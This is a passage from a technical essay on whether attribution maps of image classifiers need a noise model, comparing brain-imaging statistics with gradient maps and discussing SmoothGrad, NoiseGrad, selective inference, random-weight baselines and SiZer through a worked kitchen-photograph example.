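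None of these studies tracks peaks across a full range of scales. Bansal and colleagues tested two to five values of most settings and compared whole maps. Muzellec and colleagues varied the cut-off frequency from no filtering to almost complete filtering, but recorded faithfulness at each value, not peak positions. The comparison of attention maps with human gaze covered eleven kernel widths and recorded only the agreement with gaze. We have worked examples of peaks that jump, merge and vanish, but these studies don't measure how often this happens in the attribution maps of real photographs. Researchers could measure it by blurring each map at eleven widths, without running the model again.

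## Why the comparison with brain imaging needs a noise model

Blurring every attribution map at eleven widths would show how often the highest peak moves, but not which width to prefer. Brain-imaging researchers can choose a width and a threshold on statistical grounds because they have a noise model.

### The two kinds of map, item by item

| | Brain map from a group study | Plain gradient map of one photograph |
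|---|---|---|
| Repeated measurement | Many scans of several people | Repeating the calculation gives the same map |
| Residual variance | Spread of the scans around the fitted model | None |
| Null hypothesis | The task has no effect at this place | No useful one |
| Reason for the kernel | Less noise, and allowance for differences in anatomy | Less speckle |
| Threshold | Noise alone exceeds it in 5% of experiments | A convention, such as 15% of the maximum |

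Two PET scans of the same person doing the same task differ slightly, because radioactive decay is random and blood flow fluctuates. A plain gradient map is identical each time it is computed for the same image and network, so its fine detail isn't measurement error. The checkerboard pattern that pooling layers produce is also part of the network's actual gradient.

Worsley and colleagues isolate the noise in their PET data by subtracting the estimated effects from every scan. From the residual images, they estimate the size of the noise and its correlation between voxels at each distance, and so work out how much any kernel will reduce it. If we get residuals from a single attribution map by blurring it and treating whatever disappears as noise, the result depends on the blur. In the kitchen map, a kernel of σ = 1 pixel removes 20% of the height of the kettle's sharp spot, and one of σ =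 4.5 pixels removes about 83%. With the wider kernel, most of the kettle's evidence would count as noise before it was tested.

The null hypothesis in a brain study is that the task has no effect on activity at a given location, and noise makes it hard to tell whether this is true. The equivalent for a gradient map would be that the score doesn't depend on a given pixel, which we can check directly by seeing whether the derivative is zero. In an ordinary network nearly every pixel has some small effect, so we would learn almost nothing by rejecting this hypothesis.

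The usual reasons for smoothing brain maps, noise and differences in anatomy, don't apply to one map of one photograph. Differences in anatomy would matter if someone averaged the maps of many chest X-rays, because the same organ sits in slightly different places in different people.

Unlike the threshold for the PET maps, a threshold of 15% of the maximum always selects something, even in a map of pure noise. Searching over kernel widths requires a statistical correction for the PET maps but not for a gradient map. A gradient map has no noise, so every peak at every width correctly describes the smoothed map. We can therefore look at eleven widths, but the map gives us no basis for ranking them.

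### The noise determines which blob stands out

Take the fainter version of the kitchen map, where the kettle's spot has height 1 and a standard deviation of 2 pixels, and the stove's patch has height 0.3 and a standard deviation of 10 pixels. Suppose the map did contain noise, independent from pixel to pixel, with standard deviation ν. A Gaussian blur of σ pixels reduces the noise to $\nu/(2\sqrt\pi\,\sigma)$, so a blob of height $A$ and standard deviation $s$ has a signal-to-noise ratio at its centre of

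$$\frac{A\,s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{2\sqrt\pi\,\sigma}{\nu}.$$

The ratio is greatest when the kernel matches the blob, at σ = $s$, where it equals

$$\frac{A\,s\,\sqrt\pi}{\nu}.$$

With ν = 1, this gives 3.5 for the kettle and 5.3 for the stove, so the stove stands out more.

We need the noise model to compare the kettle at its best width with the stove at its best width, which would settle which peak to report. At any single width, the noise is the same for both blobs, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Whatever ν is, the kettle ranks higher below σ ≈ 3.3 pixels and the stove ranks higher above it.

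If the noise varies so slowly across the image that neighbouring pixels share it, averaging them no longer reduces it, and smoothing only lowers the blobs' peaks. The ratio is then highest without any smoothing, at $A/\nu$, which is 1 for the kettle and 0.3 for the stove.

The switch between these two results happens early. The table shows the best ratio over all kernel widths for noise that has a standard deviation of 1 at each pixel and is as smooth as white noise blurred by a Gaussian of the given width.

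| Smoothness of the noise (σ, pixels) | Kettle | Stove |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pixels | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Very large | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Noise correlated over just a pixel or two is enough to make the kettle's ratio equal to the stove's. If the noise were known to be very coarse, an analyst could remove most of it by subtracting the local background from each pixel, which would change the ratios again. Brain researchers can measure the smoothness of their noise from the residuals. But for a single gradient map, ν is zero, so both ratios are infinite and can't be compared.

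### SmoothGrad's standard error

SmoothGrad seems to supply the missing noise, because its repeated maps differ from one another. If the derivative at a pixel has standard deviation $d$ across noisy copies of the photograph, the average over 50 copies has a standard error of $d/\sqrt{50}\approx0.14\,d$, which correctly describes the precision of that average.

In the earlier two-pixel model, the score oscillates quickly with pixel 1 and changes slowly with pixel 2. At 15% noise, pixel 1's derivative averages 3.2 with a spread of 6.3 between copies, while pixel 2's averages 4.0 with a spread of only 0.06. With 50 copies, the standard error of pixel 1's average is 0.9, which is larger than the difference of 0.7 between the two averages. Pixel 1 would therefore have the larger average in about one run in five. With 800 copies, the standard error falls to 0.22, and pixel 2 almost always has the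 larger average.

At 10% noise, though, pixel 1 leads by 6.1 to 4.0, and running more copies makes that result more certain too. The standard error measures how precisely the program has computed the average at a chosen noise level. We can't use it to decide whether the evidence lies at pixel 1 or pixel 2, because that changes with the noise level, which the analyst chooses. Brain researchers can reduce their standard error by scanning more people, but they don't choose how much people's brains differ.

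The noisy copies are also poor stand-ins for repeated photographs. A second photograph of a kitchen, taken with the same camera from the same place, should still be classified as a kitchen. But Bykov, Hedström and colleagues found in *NoiseGrad* that noise of 10% to 20% is enough to push images across the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, and that accuracy falls significantly. They suspect this is partly why SmoothGrad works, since the class score changes most steeply near the boundary.

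### What could vary instead

A noise model for attribution maps has to specify what varies from one map to the next. The meaning of a "stable" peak depends on that choice.

| What varies | What a stable peak would show |
|---|---|
| The camera's noise | Another photograph of the same scene would give the same peak |
| The training seed or the training data | Networks trained in this way tend to use this place |
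| Small changes to the weights | Similar networks nearby give the same peak |
| All the weights, at random | The peak depends on what the network learned |

### Camera noise and selective inference

Camera noise is the closest equivalent of scanner noise. If it amounts to 1% of the intensity range, the plain gradient in the two-pixel model is 10 ± 0.07 for pixel 1 and almost exactly 4 for pixel 2, so their order would be extremely stable from one photograph to the next. But this order would still reverse for larger changes of intensity, so we can't use stability under camera noise to choose SmoothGrad's noise level.

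*Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi, 2023) presents a formal test based on this kind of noise. It models a patient's brain scan and a healthy person's reference scan each as an unknown true image plus independent Gaussian noise of known variance. A saliency method called CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, marks a region of the patient's scan, and the test checks whether the average true intensity in that region differs between the two scans.

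An ordinary significance test would give too many false alarms, because the network chose the region after seeing the same noisy pixels that the test uses. Suppose a program marks any pixel whose noise is more than 2 standard deviations above average, and one marked pixel is at 2.3. Pure noise reaches 2.3 only about 1% of the time, so the pixel would count as significant in an ordinary test. But the program marks only pixels above 2, and about 47% of pure-noise pixels above 2 also reach 2.3, so the marked pixel is not unusual.

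Selective inference uses this second probability. Miwa and colleagues vary the difference in average intensity between the two scans within the marked region and keep everything else about the scans fixed. Many convolutional networks are piecewise linear, so each CAM score is a piecewise linear function of this difference. A program can therefore find every value for which CAM would have marked the same region. They compute the p-value by comparing the observed difference with what noise would produce among those values only.

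In simulations with 1,000 pairs of pure-noise images at each of several sizes, this test kept false positives at the intended 5%, while the ordinary test did not. For one real scan without a tumour, the ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.00 and the selective test gave 0.43. For a scan with a tumour, both gave 0.00. A Bonferroni correction also controlled false positives, but it detected the fewest real differences, because an image of $n$ pixels has $2^n$ possible regions to correct for.

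This solves the selection problem, but the hypothesis is about the patient's tissue, not the network. A program that ignored the network and always marked the centre of the scan would get a small p-value whenever the tumour was in the centre. Conversely, if a network relied on healthy tissue that looks the same in both scans, the p-value would usually be large even though the map was right.

*Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* (2023) describes a related test that needs no reference scan and compares the average intensity inside the marked region with the average outside it. A white kettle against dark tiles in the kitchen would easily pass this test, whether or not the network used it to recognise the room.

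### Retrained networks

Training the same design many times, with new random seeds or new samples of the training data, gives networks whose maps of one photograph differ. The calculation can closely follow a group brain study, with each network in place of a participant. Subtracting the average map from each network's map gives residuals, which show the size and smoothness of the variation. A matched filter and a threshold with a known error rate would then make sense.

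The drawback is that the result describes networks of this kind, not the one in use. Suppose 8 of 16 networks give the kettle a score of 1 and the other 8 give it 0. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.52, so the test statistic is $0.5/(0.52/4)\approx3.9$. This is well above 2.1, the threshold for significance at the 5% level for a place named in advance. Yet if a hospital or company uses one of these networks, there is only a 50% chance that the network relies on the kettle.

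This test should be useful to a developer who wants to know what a training method produces. It is less useful for explaining one decision by one network, because the retrained networks are different models. It also takes a lot of compute, since each network needs a full training run.

### Noise in the weights

NoiseGrad produces a collection of networks with much less computation. It multiplies every weight of the trained network by a random factor drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1, computes the map for each altered network, and averages the maps. Bykov and colleagues found that ten altered networks were enough. They set the noise level to reduce the gap between the network's accuracy and that of guessing by about 5%. For a network with 90% accuracy on ten equally common classes, where guessing gets 10%, accuracy would fall to 86%.

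NoiseGrad was tested on images of handwritten digits placed over random photographs, where the background carries no information about the digit. The share of top-scoring pixels that lay on the digit was 0.73 for the plain gradient, 0.83 for SmoothGrad, 0.83 for NoiseGrad and 0.84 for the two combined. The gain over SmoothGrad was small, but the maps became much steadier when the image changed slightly, with measured sensitivity falling from 0.059 for SmoothGrad to 0.022 for NoiseGrad.

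Bykov and colleagues relate the altered networks to a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of weights that remain plausible given the training data. The spread of maps over a true posterior would measure how much uncertainty about the evidence remains after training. But Bykov and colleagues deliberately use a wider distribution, so that some of the altered networks have a decision boundary near the image, and they approximate it crudely to save computation. They aim to produce a better average map, and the spread between their maps wouldn't give a trustworthy error rate.

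A linear model shows the limitation. If the score is $S(x)=w\cdot x$, the gradient at pixel $i$ in an altered network is $w_i$ times a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, which here has no unit. The gradient then has mean $w_i$ and standard deviation $|w_i|\sigma$, so its signal-to-noise ratio is 1/σ at every pixel with a non-zero weight. At σ = 0.1, the ratio is 10 at all of these pixels, however important they are, and a threshold on it would accept all of them or none.

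### The dead salmon and the random network

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found active voxels in its brain. Bennett and colleagues wanted to show what happens when researchers test some 130,000 voxels without correcting for the number of tests. *Trawling the brain*, in Science News, reports that the activity disappeared with a suitable correction.

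The correction in the dead salmon fMRI study worked because the analysis had a noise model, though the study is often taken as a warning against brain maps in general. The researchers knew how often noise alone would push one voxel past the threshold, so they could raise the threshold to account for the number of voxels tested. A plain gradient map has no noise model, so we don't know how often noise alone would produce a bright spot and can't make the same correction.

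*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case where a method returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism, such as a network with random weights. Its main example for attribution is the 2018 study *Sanity checks for saliency maps* by Adebayo and others, which found that saliency maps can still look plausible after the model's weights are randomised. The paper argues that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates, report their uncertainty and test them against stated alternatives.

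The proposed test starts with a number $T$ that measures how well an explanation fits. For an attribution map, $T$ could be the correlation between the scores and the changes in output when someone actually alters those pixels. The researcher computes $T$ for the trained network and again for $B$ networks with random weights. If $k$ of the random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

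$$\hat p=\frac{1+k}{1+B}.$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are enough to reach the usual 5% level. The random networks need no training.

The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. One of the paper's experiments trained simple classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the internal values of BERT, a language model. The classifiers did better than chance at every layer, but no layer did significantly better than 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. Random layers evidently preserve enough of the input for a classifier to use. An attribution map could likewise look meaningful because it preserves parts of the photograph, since a gradient map multiplied by pixel intensities shows the outlines of objects whatever the model's weights are.

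For the kitchen, the test could use the highest peak instead of the correlation. We would first put all the maps on a common scale, because a random network may have larger or smaller gradients overall. We would then blur each random network's map at all eleven widths, divide each result by the typical height at that width, and record the highest peak across all widths. The trained network's peak would be significant if it exceeded nearly all of these values. This resembles the permutation tests used in brain imaging, and it accounts for the search over widths without assuming anything about the shape of the noise.

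A significant result would mean that training produced a peak that random weights rarely produce. It wouldn't tell us how precisely the peak locates the evidence on the kettle, because the random networks don't show how far the peak might have moved. Resetting only the last few layers would be a narrower test, and the paper advises researchers to report which comparison they used.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also points out that several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, a problem that no p-value removes. In its smallest example, two internal parts of a system both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. An explanation that mentions only one part predicts the output perfectly, whichever part it mentions. The paper shows that more observations can't decide between the two explanations, but setting each part separately and watching the output can.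 The classifier described earlier, which recognises a kettle from either its handle or its spout, has the same structure.

### Testing a peak at every kernel width

If someone supplied a noise model, a statistical method called SiZer would offer a way to use it without choosing a single kernel. *SiZer for exploration of structures in curves* (Chaudhuri and Marron, 1999) developed the method from scale-space theory to decide which features of a smoothed curve are "really there". The name stands for "significant zero crossings", places where the slope changes sign.

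SiZer smooths noisy measurements along a line at many kernel widths. At each position and width, it tests whether the slope of the smoothed curve is zero. It plots the results on a chart with position on one axis and kernel width on the other. The chart is blue where the curve rises significantly, red where it falls significantly, purple where the slope is not significantly different from zero, and grey where there are too few measurements. Blue followed by red, from left to right, means a significant peak at that width.

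SiZer tests the slope of the true curve after smoothing it by the same amount as the estimate. Chaudhuri and Marron (2000), in *Scale Space View of Curve Estimation*, call this the true curve "viewed at different scales of resolution". This avoids the old statistical problem of bias, which arises because smoothing flattens real peaks. It also suits attribution maps, where "at σ = 2 pixels there is a peak on the kettle" doesn't conflict with "at σ = 10 pixels there is a peak on the stove". SiZer would test each claim separately.

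The example has 201 measurements of a curve with four peaks. The chart confirms the broad peak and one of the narrower ones. The two thinnest peaks are also real, but they contain too little data to distinguish them from noise. Purple therefore means "undecided" and isn't evidence that no peak exists.

Images need a more complicated test because a slope in two dimensions can point in any direction. The two-dimensional version, Significance in Scale Space, also tests curvature. It counts a point as part of a peak if the smoothed image curves downwards significantly in every direction, and as part of a ridge if it does so in only some directions. The streak between two hills in the earlier example could show up as a ridge at a narrow width even though its lower end has no peak.

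For years this version lacked a valid threshold. Liu, Hannig and Marron derived one in *Advanced Distribution Theory for Significance in Scale Space* (2025) and compared it with the original on 1,000 images of pure noise. The table shows how many images had at least one false finding. A valid test at the 5% level should produce false findings in no more than about 50 of them.

| Kernel width σ (pixels) | Slope, original | Slope, new | Curvature, original | Curvature, new |
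|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 336 | 34 | 229 | 22 |
| 4 | 303 | 26 | 298 | 17 |
| 8 | 288 | 16 | 298 | 11 |
| 16 | 234 | 6 | 265 | 5 |

The new threshold works at each width separately. A search for slopes across all four widths would need a slightly higher threshold, because it could find a false one in up to 82 of the 1,000 images if no image had errors at two widths. In a real medical image from a gamma camera, the stricter test marked fewer pixels than the original test but still found the same ribs and possible tumours.

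Liu and colleagues assume that the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, which would be hard to defend for attribution maps. Neighbouring scores share pooling windows and patches, and in the kitchen example a correlation over only 1.5 pixels changed which object stood out. A researcher with retrained networks could estimate each slope's standard error from the residual maps and set the threshold by resampling. SiZer would be useless on a single gradient map with no noise, because every nonzero slope would be significant, so the chart would be solid blue and red and every speck would count as a real peak.

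### Whether a deterministic map needs a p-value

A sceptic could reply that attribution maps don't need these statistical methods, because we can change the photograph and run the network again. If covering the kettle with a grey square lowers the class score from 0.9 to 0.3, it will do so every time. On this view, brain researchers use p-values because they can't rerun the same brain with one part altered and everything else exactly the same.

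Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, give some support to this reply, although they don't make it. They describe explanations, including the derivative and Grad-CAM, as summaries of a function, in the way that an average is a summary of a dataset. Their definition of an explanation doesn't require repetition, whereas a p-value only makes sense if we imagine repeating the experiment, even when there was just one.

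Their main complaint about attribution is that its scores lack a clear interpretation. Different methods are all meant to show which features are important, yet they give very different answers, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. Calculating a score exactly doesn't make its meaning any clearer. The result of covering the kettle is easier to interpret, because it shows what would happen if that part of the photograph were grey.

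I think the sceptic is right when the claim is about one network and one photograph. A p-value for the drop from 0.9 to 0.3 would add nothing. But the intervention doesn't settle the kernel width. In the kitchen map, removing a small square confirmed the kettle and removing a large one confirmed the stove, and both results were exact, so anyone making the claim has to say how large a part of the photograph it concerns.

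*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts descriptive summaries for some purposes, but argues that many claims about networks are causal and so need interventions anyway. It adds that a test of usefulness can also produce spurious findings if it has no baseline. Covering any part of a photograph may lower the score somewhat, if only because grey squares are rare in the training data, so the earlier patch test includes random positions. The comparison is also exact if we try every position, but depends partly on chance if we try only a few.

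Chance also matters when a claim covers more than one photograph. The intervals that Kuturin and colleagues gave for the extra drop in score reflect differences between their 200 photographs, which play the same part as the participants in a brain study. A researcher could use a collection like this to choose a kernel width empirically, by blurring the maps of half the photographs at every width, removing a square of one fixed size around each peak, and picking the width with the largest average drop in score. They could then use the other half to test whether peaks at that width mark places where the network is sensitive. The standard error would come from differences between the photographs, not from the analyst's settings.
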